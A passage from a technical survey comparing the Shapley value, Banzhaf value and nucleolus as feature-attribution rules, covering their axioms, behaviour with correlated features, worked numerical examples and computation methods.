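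- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sum of the credits for each.
- Equal treatment (or symmetry): two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same credit.
- Null feature: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Efficiency: the credits sum to v(N).

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) calls these natural requirements on an attribution rule. The reason why they leave only one rule is short. Take a game that is worth 1 if all the features of a set T are known and 0 otherwise. Features outside T are null and get nothing. Those in T are interchangeable, so they get equal credit, and efficiency makes that 1/|T| each. Every game is a sum of games like this, each multiplied by the interaction dividend d(T), so linearity settles the rest:

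$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

The Shapley value thus splits every dividend equally among the features that produce it. Area gets 60 − 45/2 + 10/2 − 8/3 = 39.8, as before. The Banzhaf value instead gives d(T)/2^(|T|−1) to each feature in T, because a feature adds that dividend only when the coin flips include all |T| − 1 other members of T. For the flats, the two values differ only in how they divide the dividend of −8 for all three features, which lowers each feature's attribution by 2.67 points under the Shapley value and 2 points under the Banzhaf value.

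Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the axioms apply only to the rule and don't justify the choice of game. What each axiom requires of correlated features depends a lot on the game.

### What the axioms require of correlated features

**Equal treatment.** In a conditional game, a feature and its exact copy carry the same information, so they add the same amount to every coalition. The equal treatment axiom therefore requires them to get equal credit, even if the model uses only one. This is why x₁ and its copy x₂ each get a conditional credit of 1 for the model f = x₁ when both equal 2. The axiom doesn't apply to them in the interventional game, because only x₁ changes the output.

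Equal credit is reasonable for someone who wants to know which features contain the information, since nothing in the data favours one copy over the other.

The axiom covers only exact copies, which are rare except in badly cleaned data. But the credits change continuously with the worths, so near-copies get nearly equal credit. With Gaussian features and a correlation of 0.99, the conditional credits in this example are 1.01 and 0.99. An analyst with a reason to favour one feature can drop equal treatment and keep efficiency. Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that averaging over orders of arrival is efficient whatever probabilities the orders have, and that only equal probabilities give the Shapley value for every game. Asymmetric Shapley values use unequal probabilities to put causes before effects.

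**Null feature.** A feature the model doesn't use is null in an interventional game, but not in a conditional game if it is correlated with a feature the model uses. In an example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, the three features are Gaussian, the model is X₁ + X₂, and the unused X₃ has correlation ρ with X₁. The Shapley value gives X₃ a share of ρ²/4 of the explained variance. At ρ = 0.8, that is 16%, and the share of X₁ drops from 50% to 34%.

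*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that the Shapley value is a poor tool for feature selection because, in a predictive-loss game, a feature gets zero only if it is independent of both the target and all the other features. This slightly overstates the problem, since two noise columns correlated only with each other both get zero. But the objection holds for any feature correlated with a useful one.

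Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a rule that avoids this without changing the game. Their proportional marginal effects start from leave-one-out contributions and give X₃ zero in this example, whatever ρ is. But an efficient rule can't always give zero to features with no leave-one-out contribution. If two copies of a feature carry all the information, neither adds anything to the other, yet the rule has to divide v(N) between them.

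**Efficiency.** When features overlap, as in the example of the flats, an efficient rule may be unable to give each feature its full standalone value. According to *A Principled Approach*, this constraint may be undesirable for correlated or interacting features because it may distort importance.

Whether attributions should add up to the total depends on what they are used for. If a lender wants to break down a 40-point difference in a credit score, the parts should add up to 40. If a biologist wants a number that describes one gene, it is odd for that number to fall because someone measured a second gene. Il Idrissi and colleagues favor adding up to the total, a property called efficiency. They call it the critical axiom because it ties the attribution to the quantity under study.

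**Linearity.** Suppose half the trees in a random forest use area and the other half use the number of rooms, as often happens with correlated features. The forest's output is the average of the trees' outputs. In a game about one prediction, the forest's worths are therefore the averages of the trees' worths, and linearity makes its credits the averages of the trees' credits, which seems reasonable. The averaging doesn't carry over to variance or predictive-loss games, because the squared error of an average isn't the average of the squared errors.

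*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that the axioms also force a separate attribution for each output of a model. A model that predicts both the price and the rent of a flat gets two attributions, and neither can reflect that both targets depend on the same information about size.

### Young's monotonicity

The economist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without assuming linearity (*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, 1982). His published version of 1985 relies on monotonicity, the condition that a feature's credit must not fall if the game changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, equal treatment and efficiency.

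It follows that a feature's credit can depend only on its own marginal contributions. This is plausible for correlated features. Suppose new data make the number of rooms a better substitute for area, so that area adds less than before to some coalitions and more to none. A rule that then gave area more credit would be hard to defend.

The Banzhaf value also satisfies monotonicity, because it averages marginal contributions with fixed positive weights. It satisfies linearity, equal treatment and the null-feature axiom too. So efficiency is the only axiom in either set that the Shapley value satisfies and the Banzhaf value does not.

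### Semivalues

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981), in *Value theory without efficiency*, worked out which rules remain when efficiency is no longer required. They called them *semivalues*. A semivalue is linear and treats features equally, and it gives no negative credit to a feature that never lowers the worth. If a feature always adds the same amount, that amount is its credit. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) writes these rules as weighted averages over coalition sizes:

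$$\psi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k\,\Delta_k(i)$$

where Δₖ(i) is the average marginal contribution of i to coalitions of k other features, and the weights wₖ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The Shapley value has wₖ = 1/n, and the Banzhaf value has wₖ equal to the number of coalitions of size k divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Only the Shapley value is efficient.

For the flats, the three averages are as follows.

| Other features known | Area | Rooms | District |
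|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 31.5 | 19 |
| 2 | 17 | 5 | 20 |

The Shapley value weights each of the three rows ⅓, and the Banzhaf value weights them ¼, ½ and ¼. Putting all the weight on the first row gives each feature its worth alone, and putting it all on the last row gives the leave-one-out contributions. The district is the least important feature by the first row and the most important by the last. If the three features were independent and the model simply added up their effects, all three rows would be the same and the weights wouldn't matter.

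Researchers have tried several choices between these extremes. Weighted Banzhaf values use a biased coin, and Beta Shapley values draw the bias t from a beta distribution instead of a uniform one. The axioms alone give no obvious way to choose among them.

### From voting power to feature influence

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, proposed his measure in a 1965 article on weighted voting. Suppose a council has four members with 4, 4, 3 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 7. Any two of the three larger members can pass it, and the fourth member's vote never changes the result. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the motion and 0 if it can't, so a member's Banzhaf value is the share of coalitions in which their vote is decisive. It is ½ for each of the larger members, including the one with 3 votes, and 0 for the fourth.

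In machine learning, the Banzhaf value measures how much the output changes when a feature becomes known, instead of how often a vote changes the result. Liu et al. list Datta et al. (2015) and Patel et al. (2021) among those who used Banzhaf values for feature attribution. Later work used them to value training data. According to Li et al., Cohen-Wang et al. (2024) used them to find which parts of a supplied text led a language model to make a statement.

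Measures of voting power don't need to add up to a fixed total. The council members' Banzhaf values sum to 1.5 for a single decision, which is acceptable because they measure influence, not shares. The lack of a fixed total is more of a problem in an attribution. If five features are perfect copies and together worth 1, their Banzhaf values in a conditional game are 1/16 each, or 5/16 in total. An analyst who read these as shares would conclude that something else explains most of the output. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) therefore considers the Banzhaf value unsuitable for dividing a payoff. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) says much the same about sharing costs, but notes that such rules are widely used as indicators of power.

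### Making Banzhaf values add up

The first of two simple repairs is to multiply all the values by the same factor so that they sum to v(N). The result is often called the normalised Banzhaf value. For the flats, the factor is 85/87 and the credits become 39.6, 28.8 and 16.6. Null features still get nothing and interchangeable features still get equal credit. But the factor depends on the game (it is 2/3 for the council), so the normalised value is no longer linear.

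Rescaling can also reverse the sign of a credit, or be impossible. For example, three features might be worth 3, 2 and 2 alone, with each pair worth the sum of its members, but all three together worth −1. Their Banzhaf values are then 1, 0 and 0. Making these sum to −1 requires multiplying by −1, which turns the only positive credit negative. No scaling factor works if the Banzhaf values sum to zero but v(N) is nonzero.

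The other repair is to shift every value by the same amount, which preserves linearity, equal treatment and the ranking. For the flats, subtracting ⅔ of a point from each feature gives the Shapley value. This happens in every game with three features, because the Banzhaf and Shapley values differ only in how much of the triple's dividend they give to each member. With more features, the additive repair breaks the null-feature axiom. In the council, it subtracts ⅛ from every member, so the member whose vote never matters ends up with −⅛.

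The Shapley value is the only efficient rule that satisfies linearity, equal treatment and the null-feature axiom, so any repair that yields a different efficient rule must violate at least one of these axioms. By Young's result, both repairs also violate monotonicity in some games.

### When only the ranking counts

Many users only want to know which features matter most, and Kwon and Zou argued in *WeightedSHAP* (2022) that the total may not matter for that purpose. Multiplying all the Shapley values by a positive constant other than 1 breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues likewise describe efficiency as a normalisation step that people often regard as redundant for rankings.

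This shows that efficiency isn't needed for a ranking. Kwon and Zou argue that it also does harm, because it forces the Shapley value to weight all coalition sizes equally, although some sizes may be more informative than others. They consider a ranking good if the prediction recovers quickly as features become known in that order. At each step, they measure the gap between the model's output and its conditional expectation given the known features, and they look for a ranking that keeps the sum of these gaps small.

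Even with two features, the Shapley value can get the order wrong by this standard. One setting Kwon and Zou study is the model 1.5x₁ + x₂ with standard Gaussian features and a correlation of 0.6. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the output is −0.5. The expected output is 2.1 given only x₁, which is off by 2.6, and −3.8 given only x₂, which is off by 3.3. So x₁ should come first, but the Shapley values are 2.7 for x₁ and −3.2 for x₂, which ranks x₂ first by absolute value. They found that the region of such inputs grows as the correlation rises.

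The Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value for two features, so it gives the same wrong order. Leave-one-out contributions give the right order here, and always do with two features, because the leave-one-out contribution of x₁ is the gap that remains when only x₂ is known. The test therefore favours them by construction.

With 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, the total gap was 1.65 for the Shapley value and 1.49 for leave-one-out contributions. WeightedSHAP, which chooses the coalition-size weights that minimise the gap, reduced it to 0.77. On the data used to choose the weights, it can't do worse than the Shapley value if equal weights are among the options. The improvement is large, but it is in the quantity that the method optimises, and Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution.

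*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) says that Shapley and Banzhaf values often produce similar rankings in practice, and that the Banzhaf value has computational advantages for tree models.

### The dispute over linearity

Both rules are linear, and some researchers think linearity is the axiom to give up. In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) find it unclear why importance scores should be linear. The usual defence, they say, is that if each test case has its own game, with the model's accuracy on that case as the worth, one would like the credits from these games to add up to the credits for the whole test set. They reply that one can define a single game for the whole test set from the start.

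The reply works for someone who wants only the overall attribution, but many users also want attributions for individual decisions. A bank, for example, may explain individual decisions to its customers and the model as a whole to its regulator. Without linearity, a feature's average credit across customers can differ from its credit in the overall game, and the bank would have to explain the difference.

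Li and colleagues have a stronger objection, also about rankings. They score a ranking by adding the features in order and summing the worths of the coalitions formed along the way. For the flats, the order area, district, rooms scores 60 + 80 + 85 = 225, the highest of the six orders. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both put rooms second, and that order scores only 210. Both values give rooms a lot of credit for what they would add without area, but in a ranking that starts with area, rooms are always added after it.

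The theorem of Li and colleagues implies that the Shapley values don't contain enough information to fix this. For three or more features, one can divide the possible rankings into at least two groups such that, for any game and any of the groups, some change to the game leaves all the Shapley values the same but puts every best ranking in that group. The flats show how this works. Subtract 20 points from every coalition that contains exactly one of area and rooms:

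| Coalition | Original worth | Changed worth |
|---|---|---|
| area | 60 | 40 |
| rooms | 50 | 30 |
| district | 10 | 10 |
| area, rooms | 65 | 65 |
| area, district | 80 | 60 |
| rooms, district | 68 | 48 |
| area, rooms, district | 85 | 85 |

Area now adds 20 points less than before when rooms are missing and 20 points more when they are known, so the overlap between area and rooms shrinks from 45 points to 5. The Shapley and Banzhaf values don't change, because both situations are equally likely, whether we use a random order or coin tosses. But the best ranking is now area, rooms, district, which scores 190 against 185 for area, district, rooms.

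Such changes are limited. With three features, the groups in the proof depend only on which feature is in the middle. A change can move any feature to the middle, but it can't reverse the order of the other two. For the flats, the district can't come first in the best ranking while the Shapley values stay the same.

Li and colleagues also give an example with two four-player games. Ranking by Shapley value gives the highest possible score in each game but the lowest possible score in their sum. They found the example instantly by random search and say that many more exist. However, the worths in these games rise and fall erratically, and a random search is little evidence of how often this would happen with a trained model. Li and colleagues mention two earlier negative results, by Bilodeau and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, that also rely on many different games having the same Shapley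 values.

Instead, they propose rules that fit an additive formula to the worths, as the Banzhaf value does, but minimize a different power of the errors rather than the square. With more than two features, such a rule is linear only if the power is 2. The nonlinear versions still satisfy equal treatment and never give negative credit to a feature that never lowers the worth.

The theorem is only a limited objection to linearity. Any rule, linear or not, must discard information when it reduces the 1,023 worths of a ten-feature game to ten credits. Li and colleagues prove that their nonlinear rules satisfy the other axioms they want, but they don't prove that these rules avoid the same failure. Their evidence for the rules comes from ranking experiments. The theorem is also no objection for someone who uses the credits to break down a prediction and doesn't care about the score of a ranking.

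Linearity also has a practical advantage, which Li and colleagues call "inarguable". One can compute the credits for a sum of games by adding the credits for its parts, so software can process a model with hundreds of trees one tree at a time.

Young's result provides a further defence. Equal treatment, efficiency and monotonicity together lead to the Shapley value, so anyone who gives up linearity but keeps the first two must also give up monotonicity. An example is the egalitarian least core, which Yan and Procaccia compare with the Shapley value. It picks the attribution with the smallest sum of squares among the efficient ones that minimise the largest excess. In a game from Li and colleagues, two features are worth −1 and −2 alone and 0 together, and each gets a credit of 0. If both are instead worth −1 alone and 1 together, each gets ½. The first feature adds −1 on its own and 2 to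 the other feature in both games, so its credit rises only because the other feature changed. Supporters of such rules can accept this because they want an attribution to reflect what every group could claim, not just what each feature adds.

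## Minimising the largest complaint: the nucleolus

The Shapley and Banzhaf values average the contributions of one feature at a time. Neither accounts for whether a group of features receives less total credit than it is worth. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is defined by these group shortfalls.

### Excess, core, least core, nucleolus

The *excess* of a coalition S under an attribution x is its worth minus the credit its members receive:

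$$e(S,x)=v(S)-x(S),\qquad x(S)=\sum_{i\in S}x_i$$

Game theorists also call a coalition's excess its complaint. A positive excess means the coalition is under-credited. In the flats example, the Shapley values give area and district 56.2 points together. The pair is worth 80, so its excess is 23.8.

The *core* is the set of efficient attributions under which no coalition has a positive excess. For the flats, the core is empty because area alone and rooms alone would together need 110 points, and only 85 are available.

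When the core is empty, the largest excess can still be minimised. Its smallest possible value is ε*, and the attributions that reach it form the *least core*. For the flats, the number of rooms determines ε*. If no excess may be above ε, rooms must get at least 50 − ε. Area and district together must get at least 80 − ε, which leaves at most 5 + ε for rooms. Both conditions can hold only if ε is at least 22.5. The same reasoning gives lower bounds of 21.5 for area and −5 for the district, and no other combination of coalitions requires ε to be above 22.5. So ε* = 22.5, and rooms get exactly 27.5 points. The other 57.5 points are split between area and district, with area getting anything from 37.5 to 39.5.

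The *nucleolus* is the split found by making the next largest excess as small as possible, then the next, and so on. If area gets x points, area alone has an excess of 60 − x, and rooms with district have an excess of x − 17. The larger of these is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at x = 38.5, where both are 21.5. The nucleolus therefore gives 38.5 points to area, 27.5 to rooms and 19 to the district.

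| Coalition | Worth | Excess under Shapley | Excess under the nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| area | 60 | 20.2 | 21.5 |
| rooms | 50 | 21.2 | 22.5 |
| district | 10 | −6.3 | −9 |
| area, rooms | 65 | −3.7 | −1 |
| area, district | 80 | 23.8 | 22.5 |
| rooms, district | 68 | 22.8 | 21.5 |

Compared with the Shapley value, the nucleolus moves 1.3 points from area and 1.3 from rooms to the district, because the district belongs to the two coalitions that the Shapley value under-credits most.

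Other ways to pick a point from the least core include the egalitarian choice of Yan and Procaccia and the entropic least core, a smoothed version that approaches the nucleolus.

### Negative credits and the sign of ε*

Schmeidler's definition allows only attributions that give each player at least its worth alone, a condition called individual rationality. The condition makes sense for people, who can refuse a deal that pays them less than they would earn by themselves. For the flats, it would require at least 120 points when only 85 are available, so no attribution qualifies. Papers on attribution therefore use the *prenucleolus*, which keeps efficiency but drops individual rationality, though they often still call it the nucleolus. The two coincide whenever the core is non-empty.

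Individual rationality can also hide the harm a feature does. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, give an example with six features. Four useful features add 6, 8, 12 and 14 points, plus a bonus of 60 when all four are known. The other two add 5 each, but knowing either one removes the bonus. All six together are worth 50, exactly the sum of their separate worths, so individual rationality allows only one attribution, which gives each harmful feature +5. The prenucleolus gives each of them −10, and the Shapley value gives them +3. Delbianco and Tohmé also allow negative credits, which in their variance game identify features whose variation offsets that of others.

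Papers differ on whether ε* can be negative. *Seeing Through Distractions* requires it to be at least zero. In another paper, the same three researchers (Kera and colleagues) exclude the empty and full coalitions, whose excess is always zero, so ε* can be negative. Suppose two features are worth 10 and 20 alone and 50 together. If ε* can be negative, it is −10 and the least core contains only the attribution of 20 and 30. If it can't, ε* is 0 and the least core is the whole core, in which the first feature can receive anything from 10 to 30. The nucleolus is 20 and 30 under both conventions. Some papers on algorithms define excess as credit minus worth, which reverses the sign of ε*.

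### A sequence of linear programs

The standard way to compute the nucleolus goes back to work by Kopelowitz in 1967. Delbianco and Tohmé describe a later version with these steps:

1. Find an efficient attribution that makes the largest excess as small as possible. This is a linear program with one constraint for each coalition.
2. Pick out coalitions that have this largest excess in *every* solution of the program, and freeze their excess at that value.
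3. Drop any coalition whose total credit now follows from the frozen ones, since its excess can no longer change.
4. Stop if the frozen equations determine every credit. Otherwise, solve the program again for the coalitions that are still free.

For the flats, the first program gives 22.5 and freezes two coalitions, rooms alone and area with district. The second gives 21.5 and freezes area alone and rooms with district, which determines all three credits.

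The second step is easy to implement incorrectly. The first linear program for the flats has many solutions, and a solver returns just one, perhaps 37.5 for area, 27.5 for rooms and 20 for the district. In that solution, area alone also has the maximum excess of 22.5. Code that freezes every coalition at the maximum therefore fixes area at 37.5 and stops with the wrong answer. Area alone should have stayed free, because its excess is smaller in the other solutions.

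Delbianco and Tohmé found two small games in which this mistake has large effects. One has four features and two interaction dividends of 1, one for features 1 and 2 and the other for features 2 and 3. The correct credits are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Freezing every coalition at the maximum can give 1, 0, 1 and 0, so feature 2 gets no credit even though it is in both interactions. In the other game, which has five features, a feature in three of the six interactions gets 0 instead of 1.5.

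Their remedy uses the multipliers that a solver returns with its solution. A constraint's multiplier measures how much the optimum would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. If the multiplier is positive, the constraint binds in every solution, so its coalition is safe to freeze. The multipliers sum to 1, so at least one coalition can be frozen at each stage, and the procedure ends after at most n − 1 stages. A slower alternative is to compute the lowest and highest credit a coalition can have across all solutions and freeze the coalition if the two are equal. The two methods agreed on all 62 games that Delbianco and Tohmé tried.

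One can also check whether a given attribution is the nucleolus, using a criterion that Elon Kohlberg published in 1971. For any threshold, it must be possible to give positive weights to the coalitions whose excess is at or above it so that, for each feature, the weights of the coalitions containing it sum to 1. The Shapley values for the flats fail when the threshold is the largest excess, 23.8. Only area with district has that excess, and this coalition does not contain rooms, so the weights for rooms cannot sum to 1. Moving credit away from rooms therefore reduces the largest excess. Under the nucleolus, the coalitions with the largest excess are rooms alone and area with district, and giving each a weight of 1 makes the weights sum to 1 for every feature.

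Such checks are worth running. *Finding the Nucleoli of Large Cooperative Games* (2016) showed that Nguyen and Thomas's published algorithm, intended for games with more than 50 players, stops at the wrong attribution in a ten-player game.

### Cost, and the dispute over convex games

Each program has up to 2ⁿ − 2 constraints, which is 32,766 with 15 features and more than 33 million with 25. With 15 features, Delbianco and Tohmé needed about three seconds on a laptop once they had the worths. Computing the nucleolus is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for all games is unlikely to exist.

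Sampling coalitions helps with the least core but not with the nucleolus. Yan and Procaccia prove that an attribution computed from a sample can satisfy the least-core constraint for all but a small share of coalitions, with a sample size that grows only in proportion to the number of features, n. They count a nucleolus approximation as good if the excesses of most coalitions are close to their values under the true nucleolus. In the worst case over all games, a deterministic algorithm needs a number of coalitions that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/3) to meet this criterion. They therefore favour the least core, though games from trained models may be easier than the worst case.

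Faster exact methods exist for *convex* games, in which a feature's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. In 2001, Faigle and colleagues published a polynomial-time algorithm that covers these games. It relies on the ellipsoid method, a general optimisation technique that can fail in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

*Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer, 2025) proposes an alternative algorithm that finds a coalition whose excess is the same throughout the least core. Because the nucleolus lies in the least core, this excess determines the total credit the nucleolus gives to the coalition and the total it gives to the remaining features. The algorithm then treats the two groups as separate, smaller games and repeats the process. An earlier unpublished manuscript used the same plan but wrongly assumed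 that a coalition in a smaller game would do best by bringing in either all or none of the groups removed so far. The best choice may be only some of them, as Maggiorano and colleagues show with a counterexample.

Meinhardt (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, calls the new algorithm a fallacy. The property that justifies splitting the game also holds for the core and several other solutions, so in his view the smaller games can't single out the nucleolus. In this general form, the objection doesn't seem to apply to the algorithm. Maggiorano and colleagues don't need a property that only the nucleolus has, because they fix only totals that the nucleolus must have. Delbianco and Tohmé mention the dispute and rely only on the 2001 result.

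Neither method would help with the flats. Rooms add 50 points alone but only 5 once the area is known, and in a convex game a feature's contribution never falls as other features are added. The faster methods don't apply whenever overlapping information makes features substitutes, as it often does in predictive-loss games.

### The leave-one-out ceiling

For correlated features, the most important property of the least core follows from two lines of algebra. Let D be a feature or a group of features, and let C be all the others. In a least-core attribution, the excess of C is at most ε*, so C gets at least v(C) − ε*. Efficiency leaves the rest for D:

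$$x(D)=v(N)-x(C)\;\le\;v(N)-v(C)+\varepsilon^*$$

The difference v(N) − v(C) is the leave-one-out contribution of D. Every least-core attribution, including the nucleolus, therefore gives a group at most its leave-one-out contribution plus ε*. *Seeing Through Distractions* uses this bound to compare the least core with semivalues.

For the flats, the ceiling is 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 for rooms and 17 + 22.5 = 39.5 for area. The Shapley values, 28.8 and 39.8, both exceed these ceilings. In the example from Kera and colleagues, ε* is 30 and the four useful features are worth 100 without the harmful pair. The ceiling for the pair is 50 − 100 + 30 = −20, which equals the pair's total nucleolus attribution.

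If the other features already carry a feature's information, its leave-one-out contribution is about zero. If ε* is also small, the ceiling keeps the feature's credit near zero. Suppose a model predicts rent from floor area and the local price per square metre. Neither is worth anything alone, and the two together are worth 1. If the data record the area twice, in square metres and in square feet, each record has a leave-one-out contribution of zero. Here ε* is also zero, so the nucleolus gives all the credit to the price and none to either record of the area. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the price and 1/6 for each record.

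This is an instance of a general rule for games in which every coalition's worth is 0 or 1 and never falls as features are added. *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) explains that the core of such a game is non-empty only if at least one player belongs to every successful coalition, and that the nucleolus then divides the credit equally among all such players. That suits an analyst deciding which single column to delete, since either record of the area can be removed, but it would mislead a tenant who wants to know whether the rent depends on the size of the flat.

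The ceiling can't be arbitrarily low, however, because the group D must get at least v(D) − ε*, and this floor can't be above the ceiling. So ε* is at least half the difference between a group's worth alone and its leave-one-out contribution, and the ceiling is at least the midpoint of the two. Rooms are worth 50 alone and add 5 when included last, so their ceiling is at least 27.5 whatever the other worths are. The ceiling can keep a redundant feature's attribution near zero only if the feature also predicts little by itself, like area in the rent example.

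### Sobolev's axioms and the reduced game

The nucleolus has a set of axioms of its own. According to a theorem by Sobolev (1975), which Meinhardt restates, it is the only rule with the following four properties, provided that the supply of possible players is unlimited:

- Single value: the rule gives exactly one attribution for every game.
- Anonymity: renaming the features doesn't change their credits.
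- Covariance: if every worth is multiplied by a positive number, the credits are multiplied by it too, and if a feature adds a fixed bonus to every coalition it joins, its credit rises by that bonus.
- The reduced-game property: if some features keep their credits and leave, the rule divides the remainder among the other features exactly as before.

(Meinhardt's statement of covariance also allows negative multipliers, but reversing the sign of a game turns its largest excesses into its smallest, and the nucleolus then changes.)

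The last axiom does most of the work, and its meaning depends on what the remaining features are worth after the others have left. Sobolev's theorem uses a definition by Davis and Maschler from 1965. Let S be the features that remain. A smaller group T within S can bring in any of the settled features, as long as it gives them their credits:

$$v_{S,x}(T)=\max_{Q\subseteq N\setminus S}\big[v(T\cup Q)-x(Q)\big]$$

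The full set S gets whatever the settled features leave over.

If we fix the district's attribution at 19 points, 66 remain for area and rooms. Area is worth 60 alone and 80 − 19 = 61 with the district, so its reduced worth is the larger value, 61. Rooms are worth 50 alone and 68 − 19 = 49 with the district, so their reduced worth is 50. With two features, the nucleolus starts from their separate worths and divides the difference from the total equally. Here the worths sum to 111, which is 45 too much, so we subtract 22.5 from each. That leaves 38.5 for area and 27.5 for rooms, as before.

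The Shapley value has a similar property, but with a different reduced game. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, recall a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell from 1989. The Shapley value is the only rule that divides two-player games in the way just described and is consistent with their version of the reduced game. In that version, the settled features are always present, and each gets the Shapley value it would have in the game played by T and the settled features alone:

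$$v'_S(T)=v(T\cup \bar S)-\sum_{j\in\bar S}\phi_j(T\cup\bar S)$$

where S̄ is the set of settled features. In a game with only area and district, the district's Shapley value is 15, so the reduced worth of area is 80 − 15 = 65. With only rooms and district, it is 14, so the reduced worth of rooms is 68 − 14 = 54. In the full game it is 16.3, which leaves 68.7 to divide. Each feature gives up 25.2, and the results are 39.8 and 28.8, the Shapley values of the original game.

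The two rules treat a settled feature differently. In Davis and Maschler's version, the district is included in a group only when that raises the group's worth, and the attribution subtracted for it is always the same. In Hart and Mas-Colell's version, the district is always known, and the attribution subtracted for it depends on which other features are known. The second version seems closer to how models work in practice if users always supply the settled feature. The first suits someone who wants the strongest case that could be made for each group.

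### When more worth brings less credit

The nucleolus can lower a feature's credit even when the worth of all features together rises and nothing else changes. It therefore violates *aggregate monotonicity*, the axiom that no credit should fall in this case. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) attributes this result to Megiddo (1974).

Four overlapping features are enough for an example:

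| Features known | Worth |
|---|---|
| a | 20 |
| b, or c | 30 |
| d | 40 |
| a and b, or a and c | 38 |
| a and d | 48 |
| b and c | 42 |
| b and d, or c and d | 50 |
| a, b and c | 56 |
| a, b and d, or a, c and d | 56 |
| b, c and d | 58 |
| all four | 60, later 66 |

When all four together are worth 60, the nucleolus gives 10 to a, 14 each to b and c, and 22 to d. When they are worth 66, it gives 9, 16, 16 and 25. The credit for a falls from 10 to 9, although its leave-one-out contribution has risen from 2 to 8 and its other marginal contributions haven't changed.

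The largest excesses belong to d alone and to a, b and c together, so each of these coalitions gains 3 of the 6 new points. The next largest belong to b, to c, and to a and d together, and each of these gains 2. Since d has already gained 3, a must lose 1. The Shapley value would give every feature 1.5 more points.

Suppose a and the others are columns in a credit model and the extra worth comes from retraining. Removing a now loses four times as much worth as it did before, which suggests that the model relies more on a. Anyone who compared the nucleolus before and after retraining would conclude that it relies less on a.

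*Coalitional monotonicity* is a stronger requirement. When the worth of any one coalition rises, no member's credit may fall. Young proved in 1985 that no rule can satisfy this if it always picks an attribution from the core when there is one. Consider a game with five features in which {3, 5} and {1, 2, 3} are worth 3 each, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} are worth 9 each, and the full set is worth 11. Any other coalition is worth as much as the most valuable of these coalitions it contains, or 0 if it contains none. The only attribution in the core is (0, 1, 2, 7, 1). If {1, 2, 4, 5} and the full set both rise to 12, the only one becomes (3, 0, 0, 6, 3). Any rule that always picks from the core must therefore take a point from each of features 2 and 4, even though they belong to both of the coalitions that gained.

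The nucleolus does satisfy a weaker condition, according to *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*. When a coalition's worth rises and nothing else changes, the total credit of its members doesn't fall. A report on whole groups of features therefore avoids this problem. But most attributions list single features, and people often use them to compare versions of a model. The failure is a serious disadvantage for that purpose.

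### Features cannot leave

The core comes from economics, where a group that gets less than it could earn alone may leave. Yan and Procaccia use this argument for the core because companies that sell data and people who annotate features could refuse to contribute if the payment is too low. They also cite experiments in which the core predicted how people divided payments in markets, while the Shapley value had weaker support.

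None of this applies to a feature such as the floor area of a flat. A column in a table can't leave and has no interest in its credit, so a "complaint" by area and district is only a metaphor. The experiments studied payments between people, so they provide little evidence about what makes an explanation accurate. The argument does apply when the features have owners, for example when a lender buys columns from two credit bureaus. The worth would then have to measure what each seller could earn elsewhere, so the game would differ from the ones used to explain a model.

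Delbianco and Tohmé interpret the excess in a way that doesn't require any player to leave the coalition. If three features together account for more of the prediction than an attribution gives them, a reader can contest the explanation using two numbers from the same analysis, the group's worth and its members' total credit. The excess is the difference between these numbers, and the largest excess identifies the most under-credited group, which no average over coalitions does.

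This reading is sound when the core is non-empty. A positive excess then means that the attribution gives some group of features less than the group's value, even though another attribution would give every group at least its value.

When the core is empty, every rule gives some group of features less than the group's own value. In the example of the flats, rooms fall 22.5 points short under the nucleolus because area and rooms carry largely the same information, which the total counts only once. This shortfall doesn't show that rooms should get more credit. The choice of rule can change only the part of the largest excess above ε*, which is 23.8 − 22.5 = 1.3 points for the Shapley value and 9.2 points for an equal split of the 85 points. An audit that reports excesses should therefore report ε* next to them.

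The result of the check also depends on the choice of game. For the model that uses only x₁, the excess of the unused x₂ is 0.4 in the conditional game and zero in the interventional game. Whether x₂ is under-credited depends on whether its worth should include what it reveals about x₁, and computing the nucleolus does not answer that question.

So the complaint metaphor does not justify requiring credits to lie in the least core, but the excess is still a useful diagnostic. One can compute it for any efficient attribution, including the Shapley value, without adopting the nucleolus as the rule.

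### The three rules and their axioms

The last column of this table refers to the prenucleolus.

| Axiom | Shapley | Banzhaf | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | no | yes |
| Equal treatment | yes | yes | yes |
| Null feature | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | no |
| Covariance | yes | yes | yes |
| Young's monotonicity | yes | yes | no |
| Coalitional monotonicity | yes | yes | no |
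| Aggregate monotonicity | yes | yes | no |
| Davis and Maschler's reduced game | no | no | yes |
| Hart and Mas-Colell's reduced game | yes | no | no |
| In the core whenever the core is non-empty | no | no | yes |

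## When the three rules agree and when correlation separates them

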